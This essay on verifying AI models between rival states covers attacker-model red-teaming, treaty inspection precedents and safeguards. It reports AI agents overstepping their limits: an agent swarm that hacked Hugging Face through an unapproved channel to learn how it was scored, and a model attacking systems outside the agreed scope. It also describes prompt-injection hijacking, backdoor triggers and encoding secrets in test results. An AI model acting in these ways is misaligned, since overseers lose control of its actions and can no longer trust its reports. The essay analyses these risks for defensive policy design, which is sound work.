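A tested state that supplies the attacker could use tuning to weaken it and leave little evidence. It would train the attacker on a third family of models and invite the verifying state to a demonstration in which the attacker breaks those models almost every time. The same attacker would find few weaknesses in the tested state's own model. The tested state could say that its model is simply safer, and its training records would show nothing more than an ordinary choice of practice target.

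Even a small choice can have this effect. In some runs, He and colleagues penalised the attacker whenever a probe provoked a refusal. When they trained it on Gemma with this penalty, its success rate against Gemma rose from 76.5% to 83.9%, but its success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model from the same company, fell from 70% to 31%. A developer could truthfully defend the penalty as the setting that gave the best results in training. (It probably also explains much of the Qwen attacker's poor showing against gpt-oss in the table above. Without the penalty, a Qwen-trained attacker reached 66% there.)

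A positive control on a model with known flaws would miss this kind of weakening if that model came from the family the attacker was trained on. The verifying state should therefore ask for a reference model built from the tested state's own family. It could also train the attacker further on the real target and see how much it improves. A large improvement, like the one on Muse Spark, would show that the attacker had been a poor match for the target. It wouldn't prove bad faith, because the developers in the Muse Spark case weren't trying to weaken the attacker. The verifying state would do better to insist on further training in every test than to accuse its rival after a large improvement.

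### Do more practice targets help?

Training the attacker against many models is the obvious remedy, and OpenAI's experience supports it. When OpenAI's attackers trained against many targets, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, they learned to look for each target's own weakness instead of relying on one attack that worked on all of them.

There is less evidence on how well attackers transfer between companies' models. The attacker trained on both gpt-oss and Llama succeeded 90% of the time against Qwen, which it had not trained on, but every attacker in that study did well against Qwen. Against the closed models, which were harder targets, it reached 80% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 78% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the best attacker trained only on Google's own Gemma reached 69% and 70%. Training on two well-defended models from other companies therefore worked better than training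 on one from Google. For a test between the United States and China, the training group should include well-defended models from both countries.

Rewarding variety directly is less reliable. When Padmakumar and colleagues added a reward for attacks that differed from a reference set, one attacker produced more varied attacks and did better on new goals. In another run with the same reward, training collapsed and the attacker became nearly useless.

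### Time to adapt to the actual target

Even a broadly trained attacker benefits from practice on the model it has to test. Letting it query the target and revise its probes with its weights fixed takes fewer resources than training it further. In one of OpenAI's experiments, an attacker that built on the target's earlier answers succeeded more often than one that made the same number of queries in separate attempts.

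Further training on the target, which changes the attacker's weights, can achieve much more, as the Muse Spark result shows. It is also harder for rival states to arrange, partly because it takes many queries, all of which the tested state can record. Once the weights change, the attacker no longer matches the cryptographic fingerprint that both states approved, so they would also have to approve the training procedure and check that nobody departed from it. The new weights would also encode how to break the target, and the tested state would want them destroyed before the inspectors left.

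Training the attacker on an older version of the target avoids some of these problems. The attacker trained on Muse-Spark-1.2 succeeded on 73.9% of tasks against the newer Muse-Spark-1.3, which it had never trained on, while the attacker trained only on OpenAI's models succeeded on 22.0%. Most of what the first attacker had learned still worked, even though Meta had reported that the new version was better at resisting prompt injection. A tested state could provide an older model for training and withhold the current one until the test.

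The older and current models must be similar for this to work, but the tested state decides which older model to hand over and could choose one with little in common with the current model. If it had a copy of the attacker, it could also train the current model to resist that attacker. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, which now resists nearly all of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The verifying state would therefore still want to train the attacker at least briefly on the actual target, even after long practice on an older model.

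## How did nuclear and chemical arms control decide who supplies the instruments?

Arms control negotiators faced a similar choice, and they used or planned for all four kinds of supplier: the inspecting side, the host (the state under inspection), the two together, and an international body. The choice depended largely on how many secrets an instrument could reveal. Inspectors carried their own tape measures onto the other side's missile bases, but experts generally expected the host to insist on supplying the equipment for measurements on warheads.

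### Inspection equipment under New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Its *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* specified which side supplied each item of equipment. Inspectors brought measuring tapes, compasses, flashlights and seals. The host supplied the camera, and its staff took the photographs. The host also supplied the satellite receivers used to confirm the position of a missile silo, which was acceptable because inspectors could first test two receivers at two places whose coordinates both sides had already agreed on. The host picked one place and an inspector picked the other, and the inspectors then kept the receivers sealed until they reached the silo.

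Radiation detectors needed more elaborate rules. Some objects on the front of a missile are not warheads, and the host could use a neutron detector to prove it while inspectors watched. By default the inspecting side supplied the detector. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* sets out the procedure:

1. The inspecting side gave the host one set of equipment to examine.
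2. The host had 30 days to say whether it would allow the equipment.
3. If it agreed, the inspecting side brought one to three sets to the point of entry, where inspectors arrived in the country. The host could partly dismantle them before they went into tamper-proof containers.
4. At the start of an inspection, the inspectors checked the containers, chose a set and tested it with a small neutron source.
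5. If every container showed signs of tampering, or no set worked, the inspectors could use another set they had brought, once the host had examined it.

Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) write in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* that the host could examine the equipment for eight hours with inspectors present, and that the equipment stayed in a host-controlled facility between uses. They consider the inspectors' own checks rather limited. Inspectors confirmed that the detector responded to neutrons but did little to check whether anyone had altered its software.

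If both sides agreed in the treaty's joint commission, the host could supply the detector and the inspecting side would check it. The host handed over one unit of each model, with documents explaining how it worked, and the inspecting side had 30 days to accept or refuse it. Its experts could partly dismantle the detector sets and put their own seals on them. If all the containers later showed signs of tampering, inspectors could examine the sets again, which could delay the inspection by up to 12 hours.

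The host could also impound any item it judged capable of functions unconnected with the inspection. Such a clause would let a tested state impound almost any attacker model, since a model that can write probes can usually also write software and translate documents.

New START's detailed equipment rules could not keep inspections going once one government no longer wanted them. In January 2023, the United States declared Russia in breach of the treaty, alleging that Moscow had refused to admit inspectors. President Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024). The two countries had extended the treaty to 5 February 2026, and it has now expired with nothing to replace it (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026).

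The first START treaty, signed in 1991, had been more favourable to inspectors. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* gave the inspecting side the right to install its own monitoring equipment, including television cameras, at certain facilities on the other side's territory. But those cameras recorded what passed through a gate and did not measure a warhead's contents.

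### An approved list under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, responsible for supplying inspection instruments. Its secretariat owns, calibrates and approves the equipment, and the member states approve the list of what inspectors may bring. When inspectors arrive, the inspected state may check each item against its approved description. It may exclude an item that doesn't match or that lacks the secretariat's documents, but it can't refuse an approved instrument merely because it doesn't want inspectors to have it.

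Approving equipment in advance moves the argument about an instrument to a time when nobody is trying to obstruct a particular inspection. This suits equipment that changes slowly, but a list of approved attacker models would need constant revision, because an attacker that performs well against this year's models may find few weaknesses in next year's. New START's rule for replacing detectors shows the difficulty. A side had only to send a notice if the new detector was identical to the old one, but the joint commission had to agree to one with different characteristics. Retraining an attacker always changes its characteristics, so under a similar rule every retrained version would need joint agreement.

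The organisation's inspectors can also run their chemical analyser in a restricted mode, in which the software reports only chemicals relevant to the convention. A factory can then let them test a sample without revealing what else it contains.

### Two teams measure one warhead

In July 1989 American scientists boarded the Soviet cruiser Slava in the Black Sea near Yalta and measured the radiation from a nuclear warhead on a cruise missile. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had arranged the experiment with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Americans brought a detector that recorded the energies of gamma rays. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the readings showed that the warhead contained uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Soviet teams measured the same warhead with their own instruments, including a neutron detector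 on a helicopter.

Neither side had to trust the other's equipment, and they could compare their results because both had measured the same object. The equivalent in AI testing would be for each state to run its own attacker model against the same target. But detailed gamma-ray readings can reveal something about a warhead's design. The Soviet Union accepted this risk for one experiment with one warhead. Accepting it for regular measurements across an arsenal would be harder.

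### The information barrier

After the Cold War, American and Russian experts looked for a way to measure secret objects without revealing the secrets. Their main solution was the information barrier, equipment and procedures that keep the detailed measurements inside a closed system and show the inspector only whether the object passed.

*Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) describes a system of this kind. The two sides agree on what they will check, such as whether a container holds weapons plutonium. Detectors measure gamma rays and neutrons, and computers inside the barrier compare the results with the agreed limits. The system shows a green light if the object passes and a red light if it fails. If anyone opens the system while a secret object is inside, a safety device shuts it down and erases the data.

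Kouzes and Fuller expected the host to supply and operate such equipment. The inspector would then have to rely on a green light from a machine that the other side had built. The host could have added a hidden switch that makes the machine pass anything, and ordinary tests wouldn't find it because the host would turn it on only after the tests were over. The barrier is therefore meant to block signals going in as well as data coming out, so that nobody can operate a switch from outside.

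Testing alone cannot rule out a hidden switch, so inspectors also need to examine how the equipment is built. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, recommends buying parts anonymously where possible, so that an adversary does not know which ones to alter. He also recommends X-raying the parts and comparing the software with a trusted copy.

### Joint development and random selection

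The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, worked together on such systems in the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002. They wanted the agency to be able to confirm that material came from weapons without learning classified details. Mayhew and colleagues report that the initiative lost political momentum and left open how the agency could authenticate the equipment. Russian scientists later built a prototype with American support. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012), MacArthur, Hauck and Thron regard that project as only a partial demonstration of joint development.

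Britain and Norway began another joint effort in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain could not let it learn how to build them, but the two countries could still design an information barrier together. Each side could know the whole instrument without access to the other's secrets. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium.

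A jointly designed instrument still leaves the problem that MacArthur and colleagues put in their slides as "Who gets it last?" The host wants to check last for leaks before the instrument comes near a warhead, and the inspector wants to check last for tampering. Whoever goes last could alter the instrument after the other has approved it. Brotz (2019) defines the supplier in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* as the last party to have sole control of the equipment, even if a third party made it. By this definition, the tested state supplies an open-weight attacker that it downloads and prepares by itself.

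Random selection is one way to address the problem. The two sides develop the instrument together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspector then picks one at random to use on the warhead and at least one other to take home and examine. The host is the last to handle every copy, but it can't know in advance which ones the inspector will take home.

Suppose the host has tampered with *m* of *n* copies, and the inspector uses one and takes one home. The host gets away with it if the copy in use is one of the altered ones and the copy that goes home is not. The probability is:

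(*m*/*n*) × (*n* − *m*)/(*n* − 1)

The table gives results for ten copies, and also for an inspector who takes three home.

| Copies the host altered | Cheating succeeds, one taken home | Host caught, one taken home | Cheating succeeds, three taken home | Host caught, three taken home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 18% | 20% | 13% | 53% |
| 5 | 28% | 50% | 6% | 92% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

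A host with much to lose from exposure would probably not take these odds. Kouzes and Fuller call random selection perhaps the most powerful tool for authentication. But the calculation holds only if nobody can swap the copies after the choice, so both sides have to guard them, which MacArthur and colleagues warn can be cumbersome and expensive. It also depends on the inspector's laboratory recognising an altered copy.

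### A neural network is a different kind of instrument

That last assumption is the hardest for an attacker model to satisfy. MacArthur and colleagues want equipment to be simple and transparent, with no more functions than it needs and no "black boxes" that the other side does not fully understand. In their slides, they also rule out secret keys. Kouzes and Fuller would accept an older processor in place of a better one if the older one had fewer unnecessary features. An attacker model is a large neural network that is useful because it can do many things, and nobody can document what each of its billions of weights does.

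Brotz describes how inspectors could learn to trust a complicated instrument by checking it one stage at a time. They compare the design with the agreed requirements, then the circuit diagram with the design, and so on up to the finished machine, asking at each stage whether it has all the agreed functions and no others. Once they trust a piece of software, they need only confirm that later copies are identical. Inspectors can do this last check on an attacker model's weights by comparing cryptographic fingerprints, but they can't do the earlier checks, because no known method can compare a large network's weights with a list of permitted functions and show that the network has no others.

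Kouzes and Fuller recommend rebuilding software from its source code and checking that the result matches the installed version. The nearest equivalent for an attacker model would be to repeat its training, which would be very expensive for a large attacker such as GPT-Red. Small differences in how chips carry out the calculations usually prevent a second run from producing exactly the same weights. Even a perfect match would prove less than it does for ordinary software, because an expert can work out what a program will do from its source code but can't reliably tell what a model has learned from its training data.

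A neutron counter responds in much the same way whenever neutrons hit it, but an attacker model's response depends on the text it receives, and nobody can test every possible text. Developers can train a model to change its behaviour when a particular phrase appears. An X-ray would not reveal this trigger because it adds no wire or chip, and the weights that store it might also produce the model's normal behaviour.

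An AI model also differs from plutonium as a target because its developer can train it against a particular attacker, as OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red. A host can shield plutonium or substitute other radioactive material, and Mayhew and colleagues warn that some detectors may miss this, but the host can't change the gamma rays that plutonium emits. Joint development in arms control rests on the assumption that both sides can know an instrument thoroughly without ruining it. That assumption may not hold for an attacker model, because the tested side could use what it knows to train against it.

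A clean result is also easier to interpret in arms control than in AI testing. A New START detector checked for neutrons above the background level, and inspectors could use a neutron source to confirm that it worked. Testing an attacker model on known flaws can't confirm as much, because the model has to find many kinds of flaw.

The comparison may also be weaker for political reasons. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that some nuclear treaties worked partly because both sides accepted a rough balance and their own vulnerability. A state that expects a lasting advantage from being first in AI has less reason to accept any inspections.

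### Which practices carry over?

The use of sealed copies transfers well to AI testing. Each state could keep a copy of the attacker's fingerprint and put its own seals on the computers that run the attacker. However, Vavrek and colleagues assume that a host with national resources could defeat most seals, and they propose a further check. Before handing over a detector, the inspector runs it on a secret series of random settings and records the results. After the inspection, the inspector repeats the series and looks for differences larger than chance would explain. In a demonstration with a gamma-ray detector, this check revealed two kinds of software tampering.

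A verifying state could do the same with an attacker model by giving it a secret set of practice targets before and after the test. A marked change in its success rate would suggest that someone had altered the model, its software or the computers. This check can't expose an attacker that somebody had weakened from the start, because its success rate would stay the same.

Random selection is useful for the chips and computers because one unit can differ from another. It adds little if the choice is between copies of the same weights, because the fingerprint already shows whether they are identical. It would add more if the inspector could choose between attackers that different teams had trained. Tolk also notes that an inspector can no longer take a unit away once the unit has measured a secret object. This applies to AI as well, because an attacker that has queried the target may hold the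 target's answers in stored transcripts or, after further training, in its weights. The inspector would therefore have to take their copy away before the test starts.

Information barriers could keep the target's answers from the verifying state. The attacker and the judge would work inside the barrier, and inspectors would see only which goals had ended in failure. For 200 goals, that is 200 bits, about as much as 25 characters of text. The length of a test could still leak secrets. Tolk points out that a short measurement can reveal a strong radioactive source, and a test that ends quickly can similarly reveal a weak model. The two states could prevent this by running every test for the same length of time. Daley also worries that a rival may keep inspection data and learn more from it later with better AI.

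If the attacker found a failure, the barrier would also hide the evidence that makes it convincing. With the probe and the answer kept inside, the verifying state could ask for a repeat on site but couldn't run them again at home. It would also know less about how thoroughly the attacker had searched, and so would depend more on whoever supplied the attacker. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) suggests splitting equipment into modules, so that one side can supply a part that matters to it in a form the other can still trust. For an AI test, the verifying state might supply the attacker and the tested state the barrier around it. Each would still have to check the other's part, and the attacker would be much harder to check.

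MacArthur and colleagues give both sides a veto over the design, and two states testing each other's models would certainly demand one. But a tested state could use its veto to reject every strong attacker as unsafe and accept only weak ones. New START reduced this kind of risk for detectors by listing the permitted equipment in advance and setting a minimum sensitivity for the Russian detectors. States could likewise require any attacker used in the test to reach an agreed minimum success rate against reference models.

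Engineers could measure whether an attacker reached the minimum, but they could not say how high that minimum should be. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Each government based its number on how much uncertainty it could accept, not on seismology. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

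## What are the risks when the verifying state brings its own attacker?

A verifying state that brings its own attacker knows how it trained the attacker, which models the attacker practised on and how often it finds known flaws, so the state can judge how much to trust a test that finds no failures. It also has little reason to weaken the attacker, because a missed failure could harm it later. If someone else supplied the attacker, the state would have to take some of this on trust.

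The tested state carries most of the risk. It has to let a rival's model, trained to make other models misbehave, run beside its own AI system, one of its most valuable secrets. No government is publicly known to have allowed this. The closest cases are the US government's evaluations of Chinese models, which it mostly ran on its own computers, and an exchange of tests between two American companies.

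### American evaluations of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models for the American government. Since September 2025 it has published evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Most of these were open-weight models, so CAISI needed no permission. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai would have had no record of the test questions.

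| Model | Published | A finding against it | A finding in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | September 2025 | Answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common attack, against 8% for US models | Much harder to hijack than the other DeepSeek models, but still far behind US ones |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Heavily censored in Chinese | The most capable Chinese model at its release |
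| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the best US models | Cheaper than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Never refused to help in ten tasks of writing working break-in code | Resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Safeguards didn't stop it attempting break-ins | Better at hacking tasks than any earlier open-weight model |

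Most of this testing used fixed lists. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first evaluation, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. For GLM-5.2, CAISI also used its own automated system, which searches for attacks tailored to each model. CAISI ran the search five times on a single malicious task, trying to hijack an AI agent by prompt injection. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models. This small test is the nearest known case of a verifying state using its own attacker on a rival's model.

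CAISI warns that results from testing at home might differ from those on the developers' own services, especially for security and safeguards. A state also can't test a model this way if the weights are secret, so a Chinese institute couldn't test GPT or Claude. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had a milder version of this problem with Kimi K3. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the date by which Moonshot had promised to release the weights, and they ran only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted.

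### Did the American testers have a motive to find fault?

CAISI's evaluators work for a government that had a stake in the results. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the phrase "adversary AI". CAISI also lists representing American interests abroad against burdensome foreign regulation among its duties. In Congress, a November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee recommends building an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models and warns that Chinese models may have security problems that ordinary evaluations miss.

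The sharpest dispute over numbers concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro, which by DeepSeek's own figures was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put the gap at eight months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. But it had designed the set, which included private tests that DeepSeek could not check. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarked that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's data showed China falling further behind, while an independent index showed a fairly steady gap.

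CAISI took steps that a tester determined to find fault would have skipped. It reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that it was running their models properly. In mathematics, it used Z.ai's recommended prompt, without which GLM-5.2 would have scored 5–10% lower. It also published the favourable findings in the table.

CAISI's choice of what to compare is more open to challenge. In the safeguard tests for GLM-5.2, the American models ran with their developers' extra filters, while the Chinese models ran without any. CAISI reasoned that people would encounter each model this way, since anyone who runs an open-weight model at home gets no filters. That makes sense as advice for an American company choosing a model, but a Chinese official could fairly object that the tests compare Chinese models alone with complete American products.

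The tester also decides what counts as a failure. CAISI measured how often Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and found about 26% agreement in Chinese and 7% in English. Beijing would hardly accept agreement with the party as a safety failure. (The result also shows how much a tester can miss by working in one language.)

A tester's motive to find fault does less harm to a test between states than it might seem. If the tester exaggerates a failure, the tested state can ask it to reproduce that failure. A clean result is also more believable when the tester wanted to find a failure. For example, CAISI's finding that no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2 is better evidence in Z.ai's favor than the same claim from Z.ai would have been. The motive matters most for rankings, because a tester can make a rival look worse by choosing certain benchmarks, filters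 and comparison models, even if every result it records is accurate.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Each kept its tools to itself and sent queries over the internet to the other's service. Each also switched off some of its own filters so that the other's tests could run.

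Anthropic's half is more relevant because it used an attacker model. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker as a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. It started from 250 instructions and invented situations in which a target might misbehave, such as a user asking for help with a crime. The targets were four OpenAI models, with two Claude models for comparison. The main scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 was also the judge, and it normally didn't see which model it was grading.

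Anthropic used its own attacker and judge to test OpenAI's models, and found that o3 was about as well behaved as Claude or better. It found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with misuse, including requests about drugs and terrorist attacks. Anthropic also used a second attacker, based on Claude Sonnet 4, to investigate each model 50 times. In those tests o3 did no better than the Claude models, so even attackers from the same company produced different comparisons of the two developers.

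OpenAI's half shows the reverse problem. OpenAI (2025) replayed conversations in which human testers had earlier found weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. The Claude models resisted them very well, which OpenAI said was to be expected because the testers had been targeting its models. On other attacks, Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini, though in one of those tests it matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic judge.

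Anthropic's testing software, built for Claude, also caused problems when used on OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of the conversations. Anthropic had to leave out o3-pro, which the software couldn't run, and tests that need a model's private reasoning, which Anthropic couldn't see. Both companies warned readers against precise comparisons. A verifying state that brings an attacker into a foreign laboratory should expect similar faults, and would need a rehearsal to find them.

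OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on, and that its newer GPT-5 had improved on several of them. Bowman and colleagues said the same of a newer Claude. The companies had exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, a practice that states could copy. But Anthropic withdrew the special access shortly afterwards in a dispute over its terms of use, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

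The exercise left out most of the risks a state would worry about. Each attacker stayed on its owner's computers and sent only text, so the tested company never had to host it, but the tester received every answer in full. Two companies subject to the same courts could accept that, but a government testing a rival's most advanced model would probably have to work inside the rival's building.

### Could the attacker break into the tested state's computers?

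An attacker good enough to test a frontier model is likely to be good at hacking, even if nobody trained it for that. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, they compared it with the best American models on a simulated 32-step break-in at a company with about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. The American models reached step 28.5 on average. They also gained full control of the software in 20 of 41 tasks based on real flaws in a web browser. The simulated company had no defenders watching, so a real network would be harder to break into. But an attacker based on one of these models would bring much of this skill into the tested state's laboratory.

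The tested state could give the attacker some hacking tasks before admitting it. A high score would show that the model is dangerous, but a low one would prove little, because the developer could have trained the model to fail unless it sees a secret phrase. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists hidden backdoors among the main risks when rivals work together on AI safety. The paper suggests developing shared tools in the open and paying people to find faults in them. That works better for ordinary software than for an attacker model, which loses much of its value once everyone can study it.

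The tested state would do better to assume that the attacker can hack and to limit what it can reach. The attacker only needs to send and receive text to draw out a forbidden answer, so the tested state can refuse it internet access and tools. That isn't enough if the target has its own tools, because the attacker's purpose is to make the target misuse them. In NIST's simulations, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and passed on users' login details. The tested state must therefore also cut the target off from every real system.

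### Attackers that go beyond the test

The attacker could also cause harm that its owner never intended. In July 2026, during an OpenAI hacking evaluation, an "autonomous swarm" of 700 of the AI agents involved hacked Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

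An attacker model is also scored on its attacks, and breaking into the judge that assigns the score could raise it as much as breaking the target. The judge should therefore run on separate computers and send the attacker only a score.

Identifying the attacker also took time. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If an American attacker model escaped from a test in Beijing, a similar delay could be dangerous, because Washington couldn't assure Chinese officials that it was an accident until it had confirmed this itself.

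UK AISI saw similar behaviour when it tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment, with the company's hacking filters off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for on systems outside the agreed scope, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. If runs were independent and equally risky, the chance of at least one such attack in ten runs would be 97% for Astra and 48% for Sol. Other tests would have other rates, but the comparison suggests that a stronger attacker won't necessarily be better at staying within its orders.

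### Could the verifying state keep some findings to itself?

A weakness in a rival's model is useful to an intelligence service. If Chinese ministries and companies run their work through a particular model, a reliable way to hijack it could give that service access to their files. If an American attacker model found three ways to make the Chinese model leak documents, the American team could report the least useful one for the developer to fix and keep the other two secret.

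Beijing cannot rule out that someone in Washington is hoarding weaknesses in Chinese models found through the evaluations that CAISI runs at home. The GLM-5.2 report gives success rates for the tailored attacks but reasonably withholds the attacks themselves, since criminals could use them too. CAISI develops its evaluation methods with other agencies, including the Department of Defense and the intelligence services. The House Homeland Security Committee report also has a classified annex. None of this proves that hoarding is happening, but a Chinese official would be naive to assume that it isn't.

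Testing inside the tested state's building is safer for that state because its engineers can record every probe and answer, then review the record with their own judge. If the attacker has used a weakness, the record will show it, whatever the American team reports. The attacker could still stop just short of success and leave its owners to finish the attack at home, but they would need to see the target's answers.

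The temptation to keep quiet about a flaw also depends on whom it endangers. If a Chinese model would help a terrorist make a biological weapon, the United States is at risk too and wants the developer to fix it. A weakness that lets outsiders hijack the model mostly endangers its users, many of whom are Chinese. Two states that distrust each other might therefore start by testing whether models help people make weapons, where both gain from a full report, and leave hijacking until later.

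### Could the queries be used to copy the target?

Developers often train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of using it to copy American models without permission. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of words) through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation "groundless", according to The Straits Times.

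An ordinary safety test would collect far less. The main set of conversations in Anthropic's exercise contained about 26,000 answers from the target, or 26 million tokens at 1,000 tokens per answer. It would take about 38 such tests to collect a billion tokens. Many of the answers would also be refusals, which are of little use for training a copy to reason or program. A small set can still be useful for narrow purposes. Panfilov and colleagues needed only about 1,500 examples to remove a model's refusals.

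The risk grows if the attacker trains on the target, because training can take a million queries or more. It grows further if the tests expose the target's private reasoning, which the American agencies say Chinese companies have tried to extract. The tested state could reasonably refuse both and allow only a short test that shows the target's answers but not its reasoning. The verifying state would then lose the further training that improved the attacker so much in *Climbing the Hill*.

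The usual defences against copying a model would ruin the test. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that CISA and other agencies advise developers to look for accounts that run day and night without human pauses. An attacker model would behave the same way. The agencies also suggest limiting how deeply the model reasons for suspected copiers, or quietly switching them to a weaker model. If a tested state did this to an inspector, the inspector would unknowingly test the wrong model. The two states would have to agree to switch these defences off, and the verifying state would need some proof that they were off.

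Washington has more reason to fear this than Beijing does. Anyone can already download Chinese open-weight models, so test queries would reveal almost nothing more about them. But a Chinese attacker that queried a closed American model would collect answers that Chinese companies have allegedly gone to great trouble to get.

### How much could a report carry out of the building?

A hostile attacker model could hide secrets in its results. For example, if it found information about the tested state's network, it could arrange its successes and failures as a code for its owners to read at home. The size of the report limits how much it can pass on.

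A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, so a list of 1,000 results carries at most 1,000 bits. If the report gives only the number of failures, it has 1,001 possible values and carries at most about 10 bits. The table assumes that each probe and its answer together take up 5,000 eight-bit characters.

| What leaves the building | The most it could carry |
|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 1 bit |
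| The number of failures in 1,000 probes | About 10 bits |
| Pass or fail on each of 1,000 probes | 1,000 bits |
| Full text of 20 failures | 800,000 bits (0.1 megabytes) |
| Full text of all 1,000 probes and answers | 40 million bits (5 megabytes) |

Even the full transcript is far too small to smuggle out the target model. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, or 200,000 transcripts of this size. But 1,000 pass-or-fail results could in theory carry short secrets, such as three strong encryption keys, which are often 256 bits each.

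In practice, the attacker can't choose the result of every probe, because it can fail on purpose but can't succeed where the target is too strong for it. If it can break the target on 150 of the 1,000 probes, it can choose only which of those 150 to win. That allows at most 2^150 different reports, or 150 bits, which isn't enough for one key. This limit holds only if the attacker doesn't control the judge and no other information gets out, including when each result arrives.

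Every cut in the report leaves the verifying state with less evidence to check. A list of passes and fails, like the output of an information barrier, gives it nothing to rerun at home. Releasing the full text of only the failures would be a fair compromise. Twenty failures, totalling 0.1 megabytes, are enough to convince a sceptic but far too few to train a copy of the tested model. The tested state could read them all before releasing them, although it might not notice a message hidden in the choice of words.

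### What the safeguards cost the verifying state

A tested state is likely to demand safeguards that complement each other fairly well. It would run the attacker on its own computers, connected only to the target through a narrow channel, and let only a short report leave. Afterwards, both sides would watch the destruction of the disks that had held the attacker and any information it had gathered from the target. These rules would make the attacker's hacking skill matter much less and leave its owners with too little information to copy the target.

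The Open Skies Treaty, described by Bucknall and colleagues, is a precedent for running a rival's sensors on one's own equipment. Under the treaty, countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The observed country may inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carries only the agreed sensors, and it may supply the aircraft itself. The treaty also limits how much detail the sensors may record. Nobody can yet set such a limit on an attacker model, so an AI version would have to restrict the attacker's connections and its report instead.

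But whoever owns the computers can usually read what is on them. The tested state could copy the attacker before the ceremony with the disks, and the verifying state could hardly prove that no copy remained. Some chips keep a program encrypted while it runs, which would help, but both states would have to trust their maker. A sealed computer brought by the verifying state would protect the attacker but revive all the tested state's fears about foreign equipment.

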